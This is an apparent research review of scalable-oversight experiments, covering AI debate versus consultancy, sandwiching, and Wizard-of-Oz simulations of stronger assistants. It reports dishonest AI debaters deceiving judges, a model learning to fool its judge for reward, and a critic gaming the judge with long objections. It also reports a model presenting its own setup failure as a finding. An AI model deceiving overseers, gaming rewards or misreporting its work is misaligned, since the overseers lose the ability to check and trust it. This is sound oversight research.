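Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Judges saw one right and one wrong answer to each question. An earlier study had supplied an argument for each answer and short extracts from the text. Parrish and colleagues hired professional writers to attack those arguments. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose the answer they favoured, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

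The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could look through the text themselves. On some questions they saw the arguments and the extracts, and on others only the extracts. They could abstain, and under the simple version of the incentives this was the best choice for anyone less than 60% sure.

Under those incentives, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% of the time after reading arguments and counter-arguments. They were wrong 17.5% and 20.7% of the time, respectively, and abstained on the rest. When the researchers made it worthwhile for judges to abstain when they were less than 75% confident, judges gave about five right answers for every wrong one, with or without arguments. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the arguments helped or harmed accuracy.

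The judges who did not see the arguments still saw the extracts that the writers had chosen. Parrish's earlier study had found that extracts improved accuracy. The new experiment therefore tested whether the arguments added anything for a judge who already had the extracts and five minutes with the text.

### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same set of questions but did not let the judge see the story. This was a form of sandwiching, which tests whether non-experts can supervise someone who knows more than they do. Human debaters stood in for future AI, and their only expertise was that they could read the story.

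Nineteen people took part, each as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The texts were science-fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge. The researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone got right with unlimited time. They also dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle.

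A debate proceeded as follows:

1. The judge read the question and the two answers, and stated how likely each was to be right.
2. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. Each could use 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation from the story.
3. The judge commented or asked questions, gave new probabilities, and either ended the debate or paid a small penalty for another round.
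4. In later rounds the debaters took turns, so each could answer the other.

The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow, so a debater could mislead the judge about what a passage meant but not about whether it was in the story. It also held back each pair of speeches until both were ready. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write theirs, so this removed one of the human signs of lying that had worried Irving and Askell.

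In the comparison procedure, consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges had as much to read as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn only to sound truthful.

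### When another round is worth it

If debates could go on forever, the debaters might end up quoting the whole story. The judge's score therefore included a charge for length:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. The best possible score is zero.

A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 after one extra round scores log₂(0.8) − 0.05, or about −0.37. A judge who reaches 0.9 after three extra rounds scores log₂(0.9) − 0.15, or about −0.30, so the two additional rounds improved the score despite the penalty. If they had raised the probability only to 0.85, the score would have been about −0.38, slightly worse than stopping after one extra round.

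Judges have to make this choice without knowing which answer is correct. Suppose a judge is 80% sure and right to be 80% sure. Before the charge for length, they can expect an average score of

0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72.

If two more rounds would leave a judge 90% sure of one answer or the other, their expected score would rise by 0.25 to −0.47, before a deduction of 0.10 for the extra rounds. A judge who is already 90% sure should still continue if one more round is likely to leave them 92% sure, because that would add about 0.07 to their expected score and the round deducts 0.05.

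Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A judge who puts 80% on the wrong answer scores −2.32 before the deduction, and one who puts 99% on it scores −6.64. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting their true beliefs.

A debater's score was the same logarithm, applied to the probability the judge gave their side, with no penalty for length. With a penalty, a debater who expected to lose could have improved their score by losing quickly. Nobody's pay depended on these scores. The researchers paid judges by the hour and ranked participants on leaderboards.

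### Results and errors

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that a perfect procedure would have reached only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. By the end of a debate, the judge had typically seen only 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters. Consultants quoted more, probably because the judge had no reason to take their unsupported claims seriously. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent doesn't attack it.

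Judges' average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges in consultancies were right about three-quarters of the time, but they were so confident when they were wrong that they would have scored better by not talking to the consultant. When the consultant was lying, judges believed the lie 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues read the sessions that judges got wrong and labelled what had happened in each, sometimes with several labels. Going by their percentages, judges got 24 debates and 25 consultancies wrong.

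| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest expert failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest expert played on the judge's mistaken intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest expert did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |

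The researchers predicted from this that more skilled experts would make debate more accurate, because the honest side would overlook less evidence, and consultancy less accurate, because a dishonest consultant would hide evidence better. The prediction about consultancy is convincing. The one about debate is less so, because the dishonest debater would also be more skilled, and nobody can tell from these transcripts how many judges a better lie would have fooled. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this.

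Some of the judges' errors look easier to fix. In a third of the wrongly judged debates, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the honest debater had no chance to reply. A rule requiring one more round would have given the honest debater that chance.

### How much the ten points can support

The difference between debate and consultancy was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 percentage points. The calculation treats every session as independent, although the same 19 people judged all of them and several sessions often concerned the same story. The result remained barely significant after allowing for differences in skill between judges (*p* = 0.049).

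The conditions also ran at different times. Debates began in February 2023, but the researchers did not develop consultancy until June and added AI debaters in July. By the time of the regular feedback meetings, participants had plenty of practice at judging human debates but were still learning how to question a consultant. That could have exaggerated debate's advantage, though judges were more experienced overall by the later sessions, which would have helped consultancy.

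Participants compared tactics in these meetings. Judges learned to ask a consultant for the text around a particular line, hoping to find something the consultant had left out. Dishonest consultants learned they could simply say the story contained no evidence for the other answer. Both sides were still improving, so neither percentage should be treated as a fixed property of the method.

The study also covered only fiction, about which judges had no opinions to defend. In 91% of debates, their initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%. Political or medical questions would be different, as would questions whose evidence is too complicated to quote.

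### Why the two experiments disagreed

Michael and colleagues suggest that debate helped their judges but not Parrish's because their judges could not read the story, could question the debaters, and could prolong the debate until they were satisfied. Debaters have a good reason not to invent a claim they might have to defend for several more rounds. The debaters also differed, and Michael's experienced competitors, who answered an opponent live, may have argued better than Parrish's freelance writers, who responded to an old text.

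Later experiments make some of these explanations less likely. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on QuALITY stories and found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as both debaters and judges and found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

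That leaves the hidden story as the most likely explanation. In Kenton's experiments, AI judges who could read the source text did better than those who saw only a debate about it, even when the judges were weak models. Debate is most useful to a judge who has no better way to find the answer, and Parrish's judges had access to the text.

The two results may not conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared two arguments with none, while Michael and colleagues compared two opposing experts with a single unreliable one. An opponent can offset much of the harm a dishonest adviser does without making the judge more accurate than someone who reads the evidence for themselves.

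### GPT-4 and its successors

Michael and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

Judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it was arguing for the right one. GPT-4 lied clumsily, and judges who caught it in a lie knew which side it was on, whereas an honest consultant never gave them such a clear sign. GPT-4 also quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

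The results with human debaters suggested that debate had done poorly with GPT-4 because the model lacked skill, and that debate would outperform the alternative as models got better at arguing. Tests with GPT-4 alone might have led researchers to conclude that debate was not worth using.

Khan and colleagues tested this within months, using GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each speech, and a model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. Of the 30 human judges, 21 remained after a trial period. They were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% with no help. The advantage of debate over consultancy was ten points, as it had been with human debaters.

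The match is impressive, but the earlier figure is uncertain enough that the closeness is partly luck. The two studies also shared a set of questions and a co-author, Samuel Bowman, who had also worked on Parrish's experiments, so they are less independent than studies from two laboratories using different tasks would be.

Khan's team also varied how persuasive the experts were, this time with AI judges. As Michael and colleagues had predicted, verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. As before, human judges made mistakes most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

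In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that Khan's AI judge had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which weakens the consultancy half of this result. A judge that accepts almost every answer will accept most lies, whether or not they are persuasive. Michael's group later trained a better-calibrated judge and again found that accuracy rose as debaters became more skilled.

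Kenton and colleagues found the same trend, though a weak one, across more tasks. Judges also face a growing disadvantage as the experts improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examined debate and three other contests between AI overseers and stronger AI systems. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate succeeded most often for a given difference in skill, but success in all four contests fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

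### Questions with no hidden text

A highly capable AI would both know more than its judge and reason better. Kenton and colleagues therefore added questions about mathematics, logic, science and images, for which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. They also compared debate with a judge who answered the question alone, which was a harder test.

Judges usually did better after a debate than alone when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Without a hidden text, the benefit was small or absent. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse than it did alone. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak comparison because it is easy to improve on an adviser who lies half the time.

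They also tried a consultant that could choose which answer to defend. On questions with a source text, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and its judges were more accurate overall than judges of a debate in which one side had made the same choice. But they believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, while judges of debates caught far more of the wrong choices. An organisation might therefore prefer consultancy if it wants the most right answers from a usually honest assistant, but should prefer debate if it mainly wants to catch the assistant's errors.

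NYU researchers tried to create a wider gap with human judges. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who could not program judged arguments about what a piece of code would output. The models did not argue well enough for the wrong answers. In one case, the code counted sentences beginning with the word "I" and the input was "Hello world", so the correct answer was zero. The consultant, assigned to defend an answer of one, appealed to the code's "abstract logic" and its metaphorical meaning.

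Judges saw through such consultants so often that the team dropped the project. The liars were too weak to test debate, so the team did not count the result as a failure of debate. Claude 3 Opus, which the team used in the second pilot, refused to help if the prompt suggested lying. In 2024, then, people were still better than the available models at playing a dishonest expert, at least one who had to invent a plausible case.

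By 2026 the results with AI judges still varied:

- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Irving and Askell had suspected a threshold of this kind for human judges.
- In other tests, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters come up with their own answers, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible.
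- Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, report 49.2% accuracy for standard debate on expert-level questions. It rose to 62.1% when the experts could change their minds and worked together to find the point on which they disagreed.

Jiang's procedure assumes that the experts are trying to find the truth, so its success doesn't show that a judge could use it on a deceptive expert. Elasky and Nakasako's result exposes a gap in Michael's human experiment, where the judges always knew that one of the two answers was right, which real users of an AI system wouldn't know.

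### Judges with opinions of their own

Michael and colleagues had warned that their judges held no strong beliefs about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had 68 people with strong beliefs about COVID-19 judge claims about it. Half held mainstream views and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and could cite reference documents.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy hurt accuracy most when the consultant argued against a judge who was already right. In 140 such sessions, only 49% of judges kept the right answer.

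The advantage of debate over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream views, at 15 points. Sceptics improved by seven points after a debate and five after a consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their accuracy rose as much as everyone else's after a debate, so their beliefs did not lead them to reject the debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also removed the hidden text. Its 507 human participants considered claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words.

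In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That gain probably overstates the effect, because the group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups, which read the same kind of debates before discussing them, started near 50%. Averaged across the three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 58%. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

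The study also tested some ideas from UK AISI's list for improving human judgements. Combining several judges' verdicts by vote gave 62.5% accuracy after the debate, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

The experiments with human judges can now be compared directly:

| Debaters | Subject | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
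|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | Hidden stories | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Hidden stories | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | Hidden stories | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | COVID-19 claims | 60% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2026 | Little-known science and technology | 49% | 58% |

The prediction that debate would overtake consultancy once models argued well has held up. Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten points with every set of debaters except GPT-4 in 2023. The groups in the 2026 study were small enough that the difference between the two final scores could be chance, but it also favors debate.

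The human experiment was a much worse guide to how accurate judges would be. An overseer who is right 84% of the time might be a useful safeguard, but one who is right 58% of the time on a question with two answers does little better than guessing. The later questions were harder, and the debaters arguing them had no yellow quotations that a judge could trust completely. Khan and colleagues had expected verified evidence to matter, because without it a dishonest debater can make up a different story.

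### Training a model to win

Experiments with human debaters could provide little evidence about what happens when developers train models to win debates, because training involves far more rounds of trial and error than a student would be willing to do.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate training on mathematics problems. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the answer was right. Without the critic, the first model soon learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its answers got worse. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The first model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model with the correct answers.

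This supports the original idea that an opponent makes dishonesty less rewarding, although the judge was a machine and the gain in peak accuracy was small. However, in early runs the critic learned to write longer and longer objections, which persuaded the judge whether or not they were sound, and it soon won almost every time. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, even though a longer explanation might sometimes have helped the judge.

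Michael's debaters had a similar limit, 750 characters, but for a different reason. In the pilots, people given more space often didn't use it all.

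## Who can play an assistant more capable than today's systems

The NYU debaters knew more than their judges and argued better than GPT-4. A person playing a future AI needs both advantages, because the assistant must be better than the overseer for there to be a capability gap to study, and researchers would have no need for a human if an available model did just as well.

Researchers can always give the hidden human an advantage over the overseer, if only by handicapping the overseer. Whether the human also outperforms today's AI systems depends on the task, and the number of suitable tasks is shrinking.

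### Seven ways to create a capability gap

Each method reproduces some features of a stronger AI and misses others:

| Method | What it reproduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Give the wizard hidden information | Knowledge the overseer lacks | Better reasoning from the same facts |
| Give the wizard an answer key | Very high accuracy | A natural route to the answer |
| Give the wizard extra time | Thorough work that seems instant | Speed on anything unforeseen |
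| Give the wizard tools | Wide recall, exact calculation | Skill at tasks no tool can do yet |
| Use a team of wizards | Breadth across subjects | Many identical copies working at once |
| Choose tasks the wizard does well | Real expertise, even in live replies | Breadth outside those tasks |
| Restrict the overseer | Difficulty in checking the work | Any ability that current AI lacks |

The simplest option is to give the person playing the assistant information that the participant can't see, as debate experiments did by hiding a source text from the judge. But debate helped the AI judges in Kenton's study much less when there was no hidden text, so results obtained with hidden information may not hold for an assistant whose advantage is better reasoning.

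An answer key gives researchers the most control. If they want an assistant that is right 95% of the time, they can make five answers in every hundred wrong and have the wizard defend those too. But the key doesn't include the reasoning behind its answers. When the overseer asks for it, the wizard has to work backwards from the answer, and may explain it less well than a system that had solved the problem.

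Extra preparation time helps only with questions the researchers foresaw. A report that took three days to write can appear on the overseer's screen within seconds, but the wizard needs time to answer an unexpected question about it.

None of these methods produces new kinds of error, because it is hard to predict how an AI system will behave before it has been trained, as *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023) points out. Researchers can therefore plant only errors that people already know about, and even those go out of date. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe, so a wizard who plants an invented reference may be imitating an older system.

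Persuasion has a similar limit, because even a champion debater can't practise as much as a model can.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can avoid inventing errors if they use a real model and choose overseers who know less than it does. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) calls this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model, and the more capable group provides the standard for judging that work. For example, people who know no French might use only a dictionary to supervise a model's translation into French, and fluent speakers would then assess the result.

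In the comments on the post, Cotra agreed that the experts must not take part until the end. If they supplied even a few example translations, the researchers couldn't tell whether the method would work for a task that no person does better than the AI.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to try a simplified version, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave five people multiple-choice exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. Another five people answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words from QuALITY, the set later used in the NYU debates. This second group had five minutes for each question, too little for most people to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the help of an Anthropic chat model and then another 100 without it.

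| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combining their answers | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model did better than either did alone, but this was hardly a case of people supervising a more capable model. On the exam questions, the model in its simplest form scored exactly the same as the people. The two seem to have had different strengths, since participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On the stories, the model was more accurate, but mainly because of the time limit.

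The time limit did not restrict everyone equally. One person in each group did far better alone than the others, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, and Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results. Excluding them makes sense because sandwiching requires an overseer who is less capable than the model. Researchers should therefore test each overseer without help before assuming a capability gap.

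The model made people more accurate and also raised their average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the four people's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone overseeing a more capable AI would not usually have that feedback.

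One useful technique was to reset the conversation and ask again, for example by making each possible answer a separate true-or-false question. Inconsistent replies suggested that the model was uncertain. A human wizard can't forget the conversation. A second wizard who hadn't seen it could answer instead, but two people may disagree just because they know different things.

The unaided scores also suggest that a team of wizards is worth hiring when its members have different specialities and enough time to use them. Combining four people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy on the exam questions from 57.2% to 66.0%, but on the stories only from 48.6% to 50.0%. Different people know different facts, so combining answers can fill gaps in knowledge, but everyone reading the stories was short of time.

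A commenter on Cotra's post compared sandwiching to a business owner getting a contract from a lawyer. The lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants, and the owner can't judge the legal details. The commenter argued that businesses have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. The comparison suggests that sandwiching will be difficult, which is a reason to study it. Bowman's experiment leaves out part of the problem, because nobody has to explain what they want from a multiple-choice question.

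Other researchers have since replaced the human overseer. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists weak-to-strong generalization among the methods tested by sandwiching. In this method, a larger model learns from a smaller model's imperfect labels. Such experiments can help developers train models, but they can't show how much people would rely on a model.

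Sandwiching requires experts who are more capable than the model, so it is no longer possible once a model is better than every expert. Cotra expected that methods that had worked across many subjects and levels of ability would probably keep working just beyond that point. This is a reasonable expectation, but if one of the methods stopped working, there would be no experts able to notice. Cotra also acknowledged that the proposal does not directly address a model that behaves well during training and becomes dangerous afterwards.

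### Tasks on which people are still better

Cotra's first example was health advice from GPT-3, when anyone could have gotten better advice by asking a doctor. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a system that correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and the physicians it was compared with worked through simulated cases, asking for information and ordering tests.

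According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the physicians were right 22% of the time without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A generalist working alone therefore can't play an assistant that diagnoses cases like these better than today's systems, even with reference materials.

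A team might come closer. If four physicians were each right 36% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.64⁴ ≈ 83%,

the same as the system's score. But the team would have to know which of the four to believe, and a case that defeats one physician is likely to defeat the others too. Specialists might do much better, but EconoTimes notes that Microsoft did not test specialist teams.

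The cases have known diagnoses, so a physician with the answer key could still play a system that was right 95% of the time. The physician would also need to script a believable sequence of tests in advance, because someone who knows the diagnosis may order the decisive test immediately, which would look like either brilliance or cheating.

People have also lost their advantage in some kinds of mathematics and puzzle-solving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A wizard who already knew how each puzzle worked could use even fewer actions, but would again be relying on hidden information.

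*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on ordinary research tasks from the research group Epoch AI. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For this kind of work, an experienced Epoch researcher given the usual time can therefore still play a better assistant than any of these models.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. The models did better at clearly defined jobs such as coding than at tasks requiring judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. Part of the standard is Epoch's own style, so an outside expert might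 fall short too. Researchers who wanted a wizard for this work would do best to hire from Epoch.

Freelance professionals could also play the assistant. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often human evaluators judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the professional still did better on more than half of the projects.

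A task may not stay suitable for long. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models took six months to go from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Researchers should therefore try the best available model on their exact tasks shortly before a study begins.

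These results make it hard to choose a task. AI is often better than the wizard on closed questions, but an answer key can make up the difference, and participants are easy to mark right or wrong. The wizard may still be better on open-ended work, where experts can disagree about whether the participant should have accepted the result.

### A language model as the wizard

Hiring experts is expensive, so some researchers have tried using a model as the wizard. In *On LLM Wizards* (2024), Fang, Bravo and colleagues had GPT-4 play a chatbot designed to persuade people to do things such as buy an electric car or give to charity. They recommend testing a model with simulated users before letting it talk to people.

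In the first stage, GPT-4 played both sides of 131 conversations, as a wizard called Jamie and a simulated user called Leslie. The researchers varied the wizard's instructions and randomness setting, as well as the two characters' backgrounds and what they disclosed about themselves. Software then checked the messages for abuse, tone, repetition and readability.

Jamie was polite to everyone but became repetitive. The similarity in meaning between its successive messages rose from 0.53 in the first part of a conversation to 0.66 in the last, where 1 means identical in meaning. At the highest randomness setting, its messages repeated less but were often hard to read. In one conversation, the characters swapped roles and Jamie talked about being unable to afford a car.

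For the second stage, the researchers chose settings that had avoided the worst of these problems. Jamie then tried to persuade 56 drivers who didn't have an electric car to get one. The drivers rated the conversation 4.42 out of 5 on average.

Two experts also read 25 conversations from each stage and found problems that the software had missed. Jamie kept selling to people who were clearly reluctant and didn't suggest alternatives such as leasing. It sometimes assumed that people could charge a car at home, and it showed little sympathy when they said they couldn't afford to buy one. Repetition was less of a problem with people than with simulated users. The first stage was therefore a useful check for abusive messages but a poor guide to how conversations with people would go.

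Unlike participants in a classic Wizard-of-Oz study, who are led to believe they are talking to a machine, these participants heard only that they would talk to "Jamie", and the model did not reveal that it was a bot. Many guessed that it was one because it replied faster than a person could type. In a study of AI oversight, this speed would make the deception more convincing, because participants are supposed to believe they are talking to an AI.

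A model also makes larger studies more practical. Each session in Fang and colleagues' study took about 20 minutes, so a human wizard would have needed nearly 19 hours for the 56 participants, and more than 330 hours for a thousand. Researchers can also give the model the same instructions for every participant, whereas several human wizards might handle the same question differently. The model's replies still vary, though. The study also had no group with a human wizard, so it couldn't show that participants would behave the same way with either.

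Their model was playing a specialised product that nobody had built, not a more intelligent AI. A model by itself can only be as capable as current AI. If researchers tell it to act as a brilliant diagnostician, it may sound more authoritative, but it still can't make a diagnosis it is unable to work out.

Researchers can get past this limit by giving the model help that the participant doesn't see. Suppose that it solves a certain kind of problem in 40% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

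1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

The researchers could use an answer key to show participants only a successful attempt by the model. Participants would see an assistant that was right 92% of the time and explained its answers as fluently as a real model. This would not help with problems the model never solves, and an expert would have to check that the right answers did not rest on bad reasoning.

Experts can also correct the model's work before participants see it. *Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* suggests that the wizard could go from controlling everything to overriding occasional errors as a product develops. The wizards in Gu's study and the 2026 dashboard study already edited a model's messages this way. On tasks where specialists are still better than models, this arrangement could produce a more capable assistant than either the model or a specialist working at the model's speed.

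### A research assistant played by three specialists

Suppose researchers want to know whether early-career scientists would catch the mistakes of an excellent AI research assistant. They hire three specialists, in experimental design, statistics and the subject itself, to play the assistant, and recruit 60 early-career scientists as overseers. The assistant writes short reports that each use experimental data to answer a question. For each report, the overseer can inspect the data and code, ask questions, and then approve, correct or reject the conclusion.

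The study could work as follows:

1. The specialists spend up to three days on each of 20 reports.
2. Outside graders compare these with reports by the best current model, without knowing which is which. The researchers replace any question on which the model does as well.
3. The specialists write a second version of each report with one planted error.
4. They prepare answers to questions that people asked in pilot sessions.
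5. Each overseer receives 18 sound reports and two flawed ones, chosen at random. Each report appears a minute after the overseer requests it. A model finds the right prepared answer to each question, and a specialist replies if there isn't one.

The planted errors should resemble those of capable systems. In an example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An overseer who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. Other reports could omit an obvious alternative explanation, or correctly answer a slightly different question from the one asked.

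Some overseers would see the sound version of a report and others the flawed one, so the researchers could measure both overreliance and underreliance. They could also check the logs to see whether people who missed an error had opened the relevant data.

The specialists could also prepare two replies for anyone who noticed an error, one admitting it and one defending the report. The researchers could choose between them at random to measure how often a confident defence leads people to drop a correct objection. Apiza's wizard gave this kind of defence by accident.

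With two flawed reports each, the 60 overseers would make 120 decisions about flawed work. If they approved 60% of it, the 95% margin of error would be about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120) ≈ 9 percentage points,

or somewhat more, because each person makes two of the decisions. That is precise enough to detect a serious problem, but the assistant would be wrong 10% of the time. For an assistant that was wrong 1% of the time, each overseer would need 200 reports to meet two errors. At 15 minutes a report, that would take 50 hours per person. The researchers could instead put a single error near the end of the 20 reports, but the margin would widen to about 12 points.

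The study could not show how people would supervise an assistant that wrote 500 reports a day, when their main decision might be which reports to read. It also could not test errors that the specialists couldn't recognise, or arguments more persuasive than theirs. An overseer who asked for help with an unrelated subject would also discover that the assistant's expertise was narrow.

The specialists will make some mistakes of their own, even with three days for each report, so a fourth specialist should check the sound versions before the study begins. Otherwise the researchers might count an overseer as underreliant for rejecting a report that was wrong.

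## What can make these studies mislead

Suppose three specialists play an AI research assistant perfectly, and 60% of the scientists overseeing it approve a flawed report. That figure could be a poor guide to how scientists would treat a real AI assistant. They may have guessed that a person was writing the replies, expected the researchers to have planted a mistake, or approved the report because nothing depended on it. Depending on the problem, people can look more or less careful than they would be at work.

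### Conditions for a sound simulation

Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed the Wizard-of-Oz method and the variables that can confound its results. *Design by simulation*, which cites their review, sets three conditions for a useful simulation:

1. A person can imitate the future system realistically, given human limitations.
2. The researchers can specify in detail, before the experiment, how the system will behave.
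3. The wizard can keep participants convinced that they are using a machine.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for an assistant that nobody knows how to build. Researchers can instead state their assumptions, for example that the assistant is right 95% of the time and answers within ten seconds, and limit their conclusions to assistants that fit them. Testing two sets of assumptions would also show how much the results depend on them.

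Published studies often leave out details that readers need to judge the simulation. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011. Only 3.7% reported measuring the hidden human's errors, and 5.4% reported training that person beforehand. Some researchers may have done these things without mentioning them, but readers can't tell whether they did.

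Riek also found that 90.7% of the experiments limited what the wizard could do or say, while only 11% limited what the wizard could recognise. A wizard may hear doubt in the overseer's voice, which a text-only assistant could not do, and explain an answer more fully. The overseer would then get help when they were most likely to catch an error.

Riek proposed a set of questions that every report should answer, which Pettersson and Wik reprint in full. The main ones are:

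- **Robot:** What could it do, and which parts did the wizard control?
- **Users:** How did the researchers recruit and instruct them? What did they expect before and after, and did the simulation convince them?
- **Wizard:** How many people played the part, and who were they? Did they know the hypothesis? How much training did they have, and how did the researchers control for deliberate and accidental errors?
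- **Setting:** Where did the experiment take place, what scenarios did it use, and does the paper discuss the method's limitations?

*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) answers these questions in a table. Under wizard error, it reports that the experimenters repeated the experiments in the hands-on part of the study, so a second attempt may have given participants useful practice. A study of oversight also needs to report how often the assistant was wrong and what participants could have used to check it.

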